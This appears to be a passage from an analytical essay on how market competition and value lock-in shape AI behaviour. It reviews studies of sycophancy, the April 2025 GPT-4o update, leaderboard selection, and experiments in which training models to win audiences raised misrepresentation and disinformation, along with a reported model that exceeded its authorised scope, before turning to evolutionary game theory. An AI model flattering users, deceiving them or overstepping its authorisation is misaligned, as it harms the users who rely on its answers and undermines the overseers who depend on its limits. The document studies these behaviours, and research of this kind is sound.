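Customers can slow change too. A business that has built its software around one model may have to rewrite its instructions and repeat its tests before it can use another. Suppose this costs $10,000 and a rival's model would save it $1,000 a week. Switching would take ten weeks to pay for itself, but the lead on Epoch AI's index has typically changed after about seven. If the business expects its current supplier to catch up before it recovers the cost of switching, it will stay.

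The retention figures that Tunguz reported in July 2026 suggest that many users are not locked in, since even the most loyal groups had lost about 60% of their members by the fifth month. But some who left may have stopped using AI models altogether, and large companies may find it harder to leave than individuals do.

Customers can also be tied to a supplier without being tied to its values, because the developer can change a model's behaviour in an update without losing any customers. If customers rely on the old behaviour, their complaints may discourage the change, but this lock-in comes from their habits and could end if those habits changed.

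### Designers who preserve their values

Lock-in would be stronger if AI systems or their developers deliberately preserved particular values. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of human mental work. *AGI and Lock-In*, a 2022 paper by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that AGI would make it possible to preserve detailed values and build institutions that pursued them for millions of years or longer.

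Digital storage makes exact preservation possible. Suppose an institution keeps three copies of an AI and regularly corrects each digit to match the majority. If a digit in one copy has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong between checks, and errors are independent, the chance that at least two copies have that digit wrong is about three in a trillion. The institution could also restore an early copy of the AI and ask it whether its successors still follow the original values.

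Finnveden and his co-authors do not claim that every AI company could do this. The institution would need AI that reliably pursued the intended values and enough power to resist outside threats. Even an exact copy might apply its values unexpectedly in a new situation.

*Persistent Path-Dependence* (MacAskill, 2025) challenges the view that the effects of present actions, other than extinction, will fade over the long run. Values have often changed from one generation to the next because parents have limited control over what their children value. AI systems need not age or die, and their designers can choose the preferences of the next generation. The values of these systems could therefore persist even without the network effects in Arthur's model.

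Competition could discourage such faithful copying. A developer that checks whether each successor shares its predecessor's values may fall behind one that does not. Suppose these checks lengthen the time between releases from eight weeks to nine, and each release makes a model 10% more capable. After two years, the developer that skips the checks would have a model about 15% more capable than its rival's. Copying errors also produce new variants for selection to act on, so values could keep changing for as long as competition continued.

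But if a lineage doesn't preserve its values, its successors may become less willing to take this risk. Selection could therefore favour an intermediate level of fidelity, high enough for advantageous traits to persist but not so high that the checks use too many resources. The handicap from checking would matter less if checks needed few resources, and would disappear if a dominant developer had no rivals left.

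### Whether chance undoes lock-in

An equilibrium theorist can reply that lock-in is temporary, even if it lasts a long time. As in a stag hunt where players occasionally make mistakes, chance eventually moves the population out of any state, so the starting point stops mattering.

This reply assumes that people can choose again. In an urn, every past choice remains, so each new ball changes the shares less than the one before. Suppose that β is 2, the two products are equally attractive, and a fraction e of customers choose at random. If e is below one half, the leader's share settles at

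½ + ½√(1 − 2e)

With 10% of customers choosing at random, the leader keeps about 95% of the market. The other product does not catch up in the long run, because the market grows too large for chance to reverse the lead. If more than half of customers choose at random, neither product keeps a lasting lead and each one's share approaches one half.

AI customers can usually choose again, so the theorist's reply is stronger for them. But when everyone responds to the whole market, it can take far longer than any realistic competition would last for enough of them to make mistakes at the same time, as in the earlier example of 50 stag hunters. A large coordinated change, such as a new law or a new training method that makes old data worthless, is a more plausible way to end the lock-in.

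Suppose changes large enough to break a particular lock-in happen once every 50 years on average, a hazard of 0.02 per year. If the hazard of competition ending is 0.2 per year, the chance that the lock-in breaks first is 0.02/0.22, or 9%. If they came every five years on average, the chance would be 50%. Breaking the lock-in would only reopen the contest, however. In the urn with β = 2, a product twice as attractive as its rival loses one time in five when both start again with one customer each.

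## Commercial selection on the behaviour of deployed language models

Customers can influence the values of AI systems only if their choices change how the models behave. That takes four steps:

1. Users prefer one behaviour to another.
2. The developer measures this preference, or gains or loses business because of it.
3. The developer changes a model as a result, or keeps one it would have dropped.
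4. The behaviour persists in later models.

If each of the last three steps followed from the one before 70% of the time, a user preference would produce a lasting change about a third of the time.

Most of the evidence concerns sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them when they are wrong. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes it as a model exploiting the quirks of human evaluators to look better without giving better answers. Customers may enjoy flattery even if it harms them or other people, so competition could plausibly favour it.

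### What users prefer

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2026) tested 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with one of two versions of GPT-4o. Those who talked to the sycophantic version rated its answers about 9% higher and their likelihood of using it again 13% higher. They also became more convinced that they had been right and less willing to apologise or make amends. Some of the harm falls on the other person in the conflict, who is not the customer, so competition for customers does little to correct it.

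The experiment measured what people said they would do, and it compared two very different versions of a model. According to the 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, one version was instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. The first endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models did. People therefore preferred a typical commercial model to a harsh critic, but the experiment does not show whether they would want a model more flattering than the ones they already have.

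In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) ran an experiment in which 1,500 participants each made ten decisions on matters such as investments and gifts to strangers. The standard chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the way the participant was leaning. For a version instructed to be more sycophantic, the gap was 59 points. Participants found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable. Their demand to use it again, which could affect which chatbot they later received, was also lower, but this difference was only marginally significant (p < 0.10).

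Together, the two studies are consistent with users preferring a moderate level of sycophancy. Competition would then push models towards that level from both sides, and models already near it would stop changing. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies and found no clear trend towards more sycophancy over time. They suggest that existing models may already be close to what users like best. But the trend would also be flat if users wanted more flattery and developers deliberately held it back.

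Users' tastes also differ. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports an experiment in which 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then chose which one they most wanted to keep talking to. The sycophantic chatbot was chosen by 54.6% of them. These people tended to say it understood them best, but they were not significantly more likely than the others to say their choice gave the most useful advice. If everyone stuck to choices like these, the market would settle into a mixture of chatbots, with almost half of users preferring one that flattered them less.

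Some people who notice flattery stop trusting the model. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), about 1.29% of the online discussions of ChatGPT reported a loss of trust, while some users valued the support. This figure is a share of discussions, so it doesn't show how many users left.

### Preferences in training data

Developers often train models on records of which of two answers a person preferred. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, examined three such datasets. An AI grader scored how much each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which people preferred the answer that agreed more with the user, minus the percentage in which they preferred the one that agreed less.

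| Dataset | Who chose | All claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public website | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| HH-RLHF | Paid crowdworkers | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | −2.3 |

In most comparisons on Chatbot Arena, the two answers were equally agreeable. When they differed, people preferred the more agreeable one 59% of the time. That preference was often justified. On valid factual claims, where agreeing with the user is correct, the gap was 14.2 points. A model trained on this data could still learn that agreement earns approval in general.

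In the last column, visitors to Chatbot Arena tended to reward agreement with invalid moral claims, while the Community Alignment annotators slightly penalised it. A company that switched from the first source of feedback to the second could reverse this pressure on its next model even if its customers' tastes stayed the same.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's accounts of a failed update to GPT-4o show that the company measured users' approval and acted on it. GPT-4o was the model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI trained each version partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

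OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

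Before the launch, OpenAI ran an A/B test in which a small group of users tried the new version. Their ratings, their choices between pairs of answers and their use of ChatGPT suggested that they liked the update. OpenAI's standard tests also looked good, but none of the tests it required before a launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

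The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and user feedback that the behaviour was unacceptable, and that night it changed the model's system prompt. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, and the rollback took about 24 hours.

User approval therefore served both as a training signal that changed the model and as a test that helped the new version replace the old one. The update failed at the fourth step, because OpenAI withdrew it within days. OpenAI is the only source for what happened inside the company, and it did not publish the size of the A/B result, so outsiders cannot tell how strongly users preferred the flattering version.

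OpenAI said in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to let users choose between several default personalities. It also decided to add tests for sycophancy and to block a launch over bad behaviour even if the A/B results were good. Giving more weight to long-term satisfaction still selects for what customers like, but over a longer period. The tests for sycophancy, by contrast, can reject a behaviour that customers want.

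When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, some because they missed the older model's warmth, and within days OpenAI restored access for paying subscribers. It also made GPT-5 warmer, and said that internal tests found no increase in sycophancy. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, after reporting that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That figure understates demand, because only paying customers could choose it.

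This episode comes closer than the April update to showing all four steps, because the successor changed in response to users' attachment to the old model. But the trait that passed on was a friendly tone. The GPT-4o that users wanted back was not the withdrawn April version. They may also have missed its writing style or wanted to keep habits they had built around it.

### Choosing variants for a public ranking

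Developers also select between versions of a model before release. Chatbot Arena ranks models by visitors' votes between answers from two anonymous models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the site let some developers test many versions privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models are also in the ranking. They began the study after noticing that visitors saw one of Cohere's models less often than its rivals.

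Picking the best score selects for luck as well as quality. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. If random errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 11 points, the best of 27 identical models would on average score about two standard deviations, or 22 points, above the mean by luck alone.

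This kind of selection can also change traits that nobody is targeting. If ρ is the correlation between a version's score and its sycophancy, picking the top scorer out of 27 raises sycophancy by about 2ρ standard deviations. Suppose ρ is 0.2 and the rate at which versions agree with false claims has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The top scorer would then agree with false claims about 2 percentage points more often than the average version. The votes that Bhattacharjee and colleagues analysed suggest that ρ could be positive, but its size is unknown because Singh and colleagues studied scores, not dispositions.

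Developers can also train on data from Chatbot Arena. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of this data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test that closely tracks the site's ranking rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. However, the site did not guarantee that the ranked version was the one the developer released to customers. A company could enter a version that pleases voters and sell a different one, in which case selection for the ranking would not affect the model its customers use.

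### Training for sales, votes and attention

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether training a model to win over an audience also makes it less honest. They used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on three tasks:

- In sales, a model wrote pitches for electronics listed on Amazon.
- In elections, it wrote campaign statements from the biographies of real candidates.
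- On social media, it wrote posts about news articles.

For each item, the model wrote two messages, and GPT-4o-mini played 20 people with different biographies who each said which they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model on the more popular message. In a second method, which they call text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o then checked for harmful content in messages on 1,024 new items per task. The table shows the results for text feedback.

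| Task and model | Win rate against the untrained model | Type of harm | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
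| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Populist rhetoric also increased in the election task, from 27% to 30% of statements for Qwen and from 23% to 25% for Llama. On social media, both models encouraged harmful behaviour slightly more often.

The paper's summary reports relative increases, which make the effects look larger. It pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, although the two figures come from different training methods. The 14.0% rise is the change from 2.3% to 2.6% in the table, or about three more misleading pitches in 1,024. El and Zou checked GPT-4o's judgments against human ones on only 20 examples for each type of harm, too few to estimate the error rate precisely enough for differences this small.

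Success and harm did not always rise together. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but hardly more popular, and Llama's social media posts became more popular while containing less disinformation. When El and Zou described the simulated people by age, income and similar facts instead of biographies, on average misrepresentation and populism still increased, election disinformation did not change, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly.

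Human judges partly confirmed the result, preferring the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%), close to its win rate in the simulation. But no one bought the products, so no one could return a watch case after finding that it was not made of silicone, as described. El and Zou acknowledge that real users can draw on outside knowledge and punish invented claims. The experiment is therefore most relevant to markets where buyers cannot check what they are told, or learn the truth too late to respond.

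### Pressure in the other direction

In September 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do in internal tests. OpenAI thus rejected a version for a measured disposition before the public could choose it. Safety may not have been the only reason, since an agent that exceeds its instructions could also drive away customers or bring lawsuits and new regulation.

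The decision removed one version, but the lineage continued and had reached GPT-6.2 Astra by December. Running the same tests on both versions would show whether the later one inherited the disposition.

Businesses may want different behaviour from a model than people seeking personal advice do, because businesses often pay for a model's mistakes themselves. Suppose a shop uses AI to handle refund claims and receives 500 false claims a month for $100 each. The shop would lose $20,000 a month with a model that accepts 40% of them and $10,000 with one that accepts 20%. It should be willing to pay up to $10,000 a month more for the second model if it can tell the two apart. In OpenRouter's figures from August 2026, most traffic went to cheap models, but the figures don't measure how much reliability mattered to those customers.

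Laws and company rules can also limit what competition rewards. El and Zou point out that Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive sales practices. When they tried to train GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, OpenAI rejected the election task under its rules, which had no comparable restriction on sales or social media. A fall in election disinformation from OpenAI's models could therefore result from such rules even if voters rewarded disinformation.

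### Separating selection from other causes

Sycophancy can also increase without any customer choosing it. Developers often use one AI model to score another's answers during training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model using a scorer instructed to stress values such as empathy and supportiveness. The trained model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than models whose scorer was instructed to play those values down. They chose these values because they were likely to have this effect, and values picked at random had effects in both directions. A company that only wanted a kind model could therefore get a sycophantic one by mistake.

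Personal information had a larger effect, with a user profile placed just before a question raising inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models. A new memory feature could therefore make every company's models more sycophantic at once. Sycophancy would then spread without selection, as with the changes in open-model families.

A developer can also respond to its own measurements much faster than selection acts in the market. Suppose a flattering version of a model keeps 41% of its users after five months and an otherwise identical version keeps 40%, an advantage of about 0.025 per five months. Through retention alone, the flattering version would take more than 75 years to grow from 1% to half of users. But a company could detect the difference in an experiment with about 38,000 users in each group and give everyone the flattering version in its next release. A weak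 preference can therefore have a large effect or none, depending on whether the developer optimises for it or ignores it.

### Evidence that would settle the question

The evidence is uneven across the four steps:

| Evidence | Users prefer it | Developer measures it | Developer acts on it | It persists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Yes, compared with a harsh critic | Not studied | Not studied | Not studied |
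| Conlon and Schwardmann | No, for extra sycophancy | Not studied | Not studied | No clear trend across models |
| Bhattacharjee and colleagues | Slightly, depending on who is asked | Yes, in datasets | Not shown | Not studied |
| GPT-4o update | Yes, in short tests | Yes | Yes | No, withdrawn within days |
| Demand to keep GPT-4o | Yes, among some users | Yes | Yes | Possibly, as a warmer tone |
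| Singh and colleagues | Preferred traits unknown | Yes | Private testing made it possible | Unknown |
| El and Zou | Yes, mostly in simulation | In the laboratory | In the laboratory | Not studied |

Persistence has the least support. To test it, researchers would have to measure the same dispositions in every major release for several years and compare them with each model's market share and user retention. They would also have to control for price and ability, since a more capable model can win customers even if they dislike how it behaves.

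Researchers might need a long time to get an answer from public data of this kind. Suppose models' monthly growth rates vary by a standard deviation of 0.2 for reasons unrelated to sycophancy. With 20 models, researchers could reliably detect a growth advantage for a model one standard deviation more sycophantic than average only if the advantage were at least about 0.09 a month. An advantage of 0.04 a month would take such a model from 1% to half of the market in under ten years, but researchers would need about 100 models to detect it reliably.

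Developers could answer the question faster with experiments. A company could randomly assign users to two versions of a model that differ only in how readily they agree with the user, and record retention and payments for several months. It would then need to publish which version it kept and why, and how its next few models scored on the same tests. Without the stated reason, outsiders could not tell commercial selection from a decision made on principle or on legal advice.

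Retraining can change a model regardless of what customers prefer, so the experiment also needs a comparison without selection, like the neutral condition in the earlier simulated market. A developer could train two successors from the same model, one with user ratings among its reward signals and one without. If both became equally sycophantic, something else in the training would be the cause. If only the model trained with user ratings became sycophantic, and the company released it because users stayed longer, the experiment would show the first three steps. Repeating the tests on later models would show whether the fourth step had also occurred.

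Comparing countries could help isolate the effect of law. If one country made companies liable for harm caused by flattering advice, and models became less sycophantic there but not elsewhere, the law would be the likely cause. If a company changed its model everywhere to avoid maintaining two versions, researchers would have to compare that model with those of competitors that did not sell in that country.

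## Predictions that do not need an equilibrium

An experiment on user retention can show which of two behaviours is gaining customers now, even if nobody knows where competition would eventually settle. Some critics of evolutionary game theory want forecasters to rely more on how populations change and less on tests of stability. Defenders of those tests value them as a quick first step.

### The dispute over ESS methodology

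In *The Limits of ESS Methodology*, Huttegger and Zollman (2010) separate the ESS as a mathematical concept from a common way of using it, in which researchers describe a situation as a game, find its ESSs and treat those as the possible outcomes. The ESS conditions show that a behaviour would last once it was common, but not that a population would ever adopt it.

Their main example is the Sir Philip Sidney game, which Maynard Smith devised in 1991 to explain honest signals between animals whose interests conflict. A chick is either needy or healthy, and its parent cannot tell which. The chick can beg at a cost c to itself, and the parent can feed it at a cost d. Food is worth a to a needy chick and b to a healthy one. Because they are related, each also counts the other's gains and losses at a fraction k of its own. Begging for food therefore costs the chick c + kd in total, and only needy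 chicks beg if

a > c + kd > b

With a = 0.9, b = 0.3, d = 0.4 and k = 0.5, this holds when c is between 0.1 and 0.7. Honest begging is then the only ESS.

A population can also settle into a state where no chick begs and parents decide without any signal. This state is not an ESS because, when nobody begs, a parent who would respond to begging does just as well as one who wouldn't. Yet under the replicator equation, more starting populations end up there than at honest begging. Huttegger and Zollman report in *Methodology in Biological Game Theory* that in some versions of the game, fewer than 20% of random starting populations reached honest begging. *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories* tested 1,000 versions with random payoffs, using 1,000 random starting populations for each. In almost half of the versions, hardly any starting populations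 led to honest begging.

If begging reduces fitness too little to keep healthy chicks quiet, some of them beg too, and parents feed only some of the chicks that beg. This partly honest state is not an ESS either, but Huttegger and Zollman found that many more starting populations seem to evolve toward it than toward the honest ESS in similar cases.

These percentages are calculated as if every starting mix were equally likely. If parents already responded to cries for some other reason, honest begging could evolve much more often than the simulations suggest. *The Limitations of Equilibrium Concepts in Evolutionary Games* (Mohseni, 2019) makes a more general criticism that does not depend on starting points. It finds that every equilibrium concept includes states that are not stable under the replicator equation or leaves out states that are, and usually does both.

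One argument for equilibrium analysis is that it needs little information. Leimar and McNamara (2023) explain in *Game theory in biology* that biologists look for stable endpoints because following a population's path would require detailed assumptions about genetics. In a game with ten strategies, a strategy is an ESS if each of the other nine does strictly worse against it than it does against itself, so nine comparisons can be enough to identify one. A simulation of the same game needs all 100 payoffs, the starting share of each strategy and a rule for how players switch.

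The test can also identify fragile outcomes. In the single-round prisoner's dilemma used earlier, a defector among cooperators gets 7 while the cooperators get 5, so universal cooperation won't last unless something changes the payoffs or who meets whom. A forecaster can conclude this without knowing how fast defection would spread. Huttegger and Zollman accept this use of the test and call equilibrium concepts indispensable. They object only to treating an ESS as a likely outcome without studying how a population would get there.

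### Firms that behave as if they optimise

In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), Armen Alchian argued that economists can predict which firms will survive even if no firm knows how to maximise its profit. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they had picked at random, when only one road had petrol stations. An economist who knew which road had petrol could predict where to find the travellers still on the move.

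In 1953, Milton Friedman drew a stronger conclusion than Alchian, arguing that economists can treat firms as if they maximised their expected returns, because firms that behave very differently are unlikely to stay in business. This implies that the surviving firms' behaviour is close to the best possible, whereas Alchian's argument requires only that some firms do better than others under current conditions.

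Sidney Winter objected in 1964 that selection can favour a way of making decisions only if firms keep using it and the profitable ones grow. A firm may choose the right output today by luck, or by a habit that will fail when prices change. The same problem arises in AI when a developer redesigns a successful model.

Lawrence Blume and David Easley later studied when market selection favours profit-maximising firms, as Friedman expected. In their 2002 model, it did so when firms could grow only by reinvesting their own earnings, but not always when they could also raise money from investors. Leading AI developers depend heavily on investors, so their market is closer to the second case.

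Blume and Easley showed in 1992 that selection among investors can favour those who don't have the highest expected wealth. Suppose two traders repeatedly bet at even odds on an event with a 60% chance. One stakes 60% of her wealth each time, which raises her expected wealth by 12% per bet. The other stakes 20%, for an expected gain of 4%. But over many bets, the first trader's wealth typically shrinks by about 8% per bet while the second's grows by about 2%, so the second ends up with nearly all the money. A forecaster who assumed that selection maximises expected wealth would wrongly predict that the first trader would end up richer.

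### The present direction of selection

Like Alchian's economist, a forecaster can ask which type current conditions favour. Suppose that 90% of the AI agents on a platform check their work twice and 10% check it once. Customers see the price of the second check on their bills but rarely notice the errors it prevents, so agents that check once have a growth advantage of 0.1 per round. Equilibrium analysis predicts that they will eventually make up 100% of the agents. Their share after 20 rounds is about 45%, by the earlier formula for a constant advantage.

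A forecaster needs only the sign of the difference in growth rates to predict the direction of change. The size of that difference also gives the initial speed, which is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.9 percentage points per round. Neither calculation requires knowing the payoffs in populations that don't exist yet.

Biologists use the selection gradient for behaviour that varies by degree. Let W(y, x) be the fitness of a rare agent that checks a share y of its work while all others check a share x. The gradient is the slope of W as y changes, measured at y = x. If it is positive, selection favours slightly more checking.

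The gradient can point away from an ESS. Suppose that

W(y, x) = −(y − 0.5)² + 3(y − 0.5)(x − 0.5)

If every agent checks half of its work, an agent that checks more or less does worse, so checking half is an ESS. But if every agent checks 60%, an agent that checks 65% does best, and selection moves the population further from half. Leimar and McNamara therefore regard an ESS as a realistic endpoint only if selection also leads back to it from nearby, a property called convergence stability.

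Claims about AI values can still hold in this limited form. For example, a costly disposition loses share to a cheaper alternative as long as buyers see its cost but not its benefit. This does not imply that the disposition will disappear. If customers began to notice errors after 15 rounds and the advantage of checking once became −0.1, agents that check once would make up 23% of the population after 20 rounds instead of 45%.

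The claim also concerns only selection, and developers could add a second check to every agent in the next update. Even if they don't, how traits pass to the next generation can matter. *The phenotypic gambit* (Rubin, 2016) shows that predictions based only on the fitness of visible traits can fail because they ignore the genes behind those traits. Similarly, customers choose between agents by their behaviour, while developers reuse data and training methods that may affect several behaviours at once.

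A worse strategy can also persist if players do not simply copy success. Hofbauer and Sandholm (2010) proved that a broad class of evolutionary dynamics fails, in some games, to eliminate strictly dominated strategies, meaning those that always do worse than some alternative. For example, developers might adopt any approach that currently does better than average. If the market cycles like rock-paper-scissors, they may then adopt a slightly worse version of scissors whenever scissors does well, even though ordinary scissors always does better.

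### Testing newcomers against today's population

The ESS test compares a newcomer with a population already at equilibrium. A forecaster can instead compare the newcomer with the current population, which requires knowing each type's current share and the newcomer's payoff against it. The newcomer spreads at first if its fitness is above the population's average.

Suppose a developer releases agents that make a second check only on important tasks. Their growth rate per round is 0.05 higher than that of agents that always check twice, and 0.05 lower than that of agents that check once. If all existing agents checked once, the new agents' share would shrink from the start, so they would fail an ESS test.

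In today's population, most agents check twice, and average growth is only about 0.01 above the growth of those agents. The new agents therefore gain share at first, at a rate of about 0.04 per round. If they enter with a 1% share, replacing agents that always check twice, they reach about 1.6% after 22 rounds. By then, agents that check once have become common enough to raise average growth to the new agents' rate. The new agents then decline, but they don't fall below 1% until about round 44. If competition stopped before then, they would end with a larger share than they started with, even though they can't invade the equilibrium.

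So an equilibrium argument that conscientious AI agents cannot enter a careless market is weak evidence about whether they can gain users now. Passing the current test shows that a newcomer can start to grow, but it doesn't show how far the newcomer will get. The result also depends on newcomers starting with a small share of the market.

### A forecast for a fixed date

A finite-time forecast requires a starting share, a growth advantage and a number of rounds. Forecasting a range also requires the uncertainty in these numbers and the chance that competition ends early.

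A forecaster could estimate the advantage s by measuring how much the odds changed between two surveys. With s = 0.1, the share of agents that check once would have risen from 6.3% to 10% over the last five rounds. If each survey covered about 450 randomly chosen agents, the estimate of s would have a standard error of about 0.05. With that error, 90% of the forecasts for round 20 would fall between 14% and 81%, if s stays constant.

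Now suppose that the hazard of competition ending is 0.05 per round and that an early end freezes the shares. There is then only a 37% chance of reaching round 20. The table gives the forecast share of agents that check once at round 20, or at the end of competition if that comes first:

| Uncertainty in the forecast | Median | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 45% |
| Error in s | 45% | 14% to 81% |
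| Possible early end | 31% | 11% to 45% |
| Both | 24% | 10% to 73% |

In every row, the median is closer to the starting share of 10% than to the equilibrium of 100%. With both kinds of uncertainty, agents that check once have only about a 20% chance of being in the majority, but a 98% chance of having gained share, because the estimate of s is two standard errors above zero. A forecaster can therefore be confident about the direction of change while knowing little about its size.

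A mistaken estimate of a constant s pushes the forecast in the same direction every round, so the errors accumulate. If s instead averaged exactly 0.1 but varied independently from round to round with a standard deviation of 0.05, the good and bad rounds would partly cancel. Without an early end, 90% of forecasts would fall between 36% and 54%.

The equilibrium is a good forecast when there is enough time. With s = 0.1, agents that check once make up more than 99.9% of the population after 100 rounds if the competition doesn't end early. The path to equilibrium makes little difference to a forecast for that date, even if a critic is right that equilibrium analysis ignores it.

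A claim about AI values in this form needs a date and a probability, such as a 20% chance that by round 20 most agents will check their work only once. Hendrycks's and Millidge's forecasts do not give the growth advantages or the number of rounds needed to make such a claim. The claim would fail if customers' reactions changed, unless the forecaster allowed s to vary over time.

### Many starting points and histories

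When payoffs depend on the mix of strategies, or chance strongly affects the outcome, a forecaster can simulate many possible histories. The inputs are the strategies, their payoffs, a rule for how agents or developers adopt them, and a range of starting mixes. The output is the share of simulated histories that reach each outcome by a chosen date.

In the checking example, suppose the surveys show only that the starting share of agents that check once is between 5% and 20%. With s = 0.1, their share after 20 rounds would be between 28% and 65%. An equilibrium forecast would be 100% from either starting share.

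Chance matters more when there are few competitors. If the 10% is one company out of ten, that company's approach has a 15% chance of eventually taking over and an 85% chance of disappearing under the Moran process, assuming an advantage of 0.1 corresponds to a relative fitness of about 1.1.

Simulation can also find outcomes that an ESS test leaves out. Huttegger and Zollman describe a signalling game on a grid in which players interact only with their neighbours. Every run ended with two different signalling systems side by side, a mixture that is not an ESS.

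However, the results depend on the adoption rule, so a forecaster has to know how players change their behaviour, even in a simple game. *Maynard Smith revisited* replaces selection with reinforcement learning in the Sir Philip Sidney game. Within a certain range of payoffs, most runs ended with the parent giving food without needing a signal, though this happened less often near the edge of that range.

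These predictions also depend on which strategies the modeller includes. In *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, García and Traulsen (2025) examined simulations of the repeated prisoner's dilemma with three strategies: always cooperate, always defect and tit-for-tat. Unconditional cooperators earn as much as tit-for-tat players when there are no defectors, so their share can rise by chance. Once there are enough of them, defectors can invade. When García and Traulsen included every strategy that responds to the opponent's last move, the population cooperated somewhat less than with the original three.

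They recommend starting with a systematic set of strategies instead of picking a few by intuition. This is hard to do for commercial AI agents because outsiders may not know how they work.

Simulation-based claims about AI values are therefore strongest as comparisons under stated assumptions. For example, the earlier Moran experiments with Claude Sonnet 4.6 support the claim that accidental moves helped aggressive agents in that set of strategies. They don't show how often aggressive agents would take over real markets where agents make mistakes.
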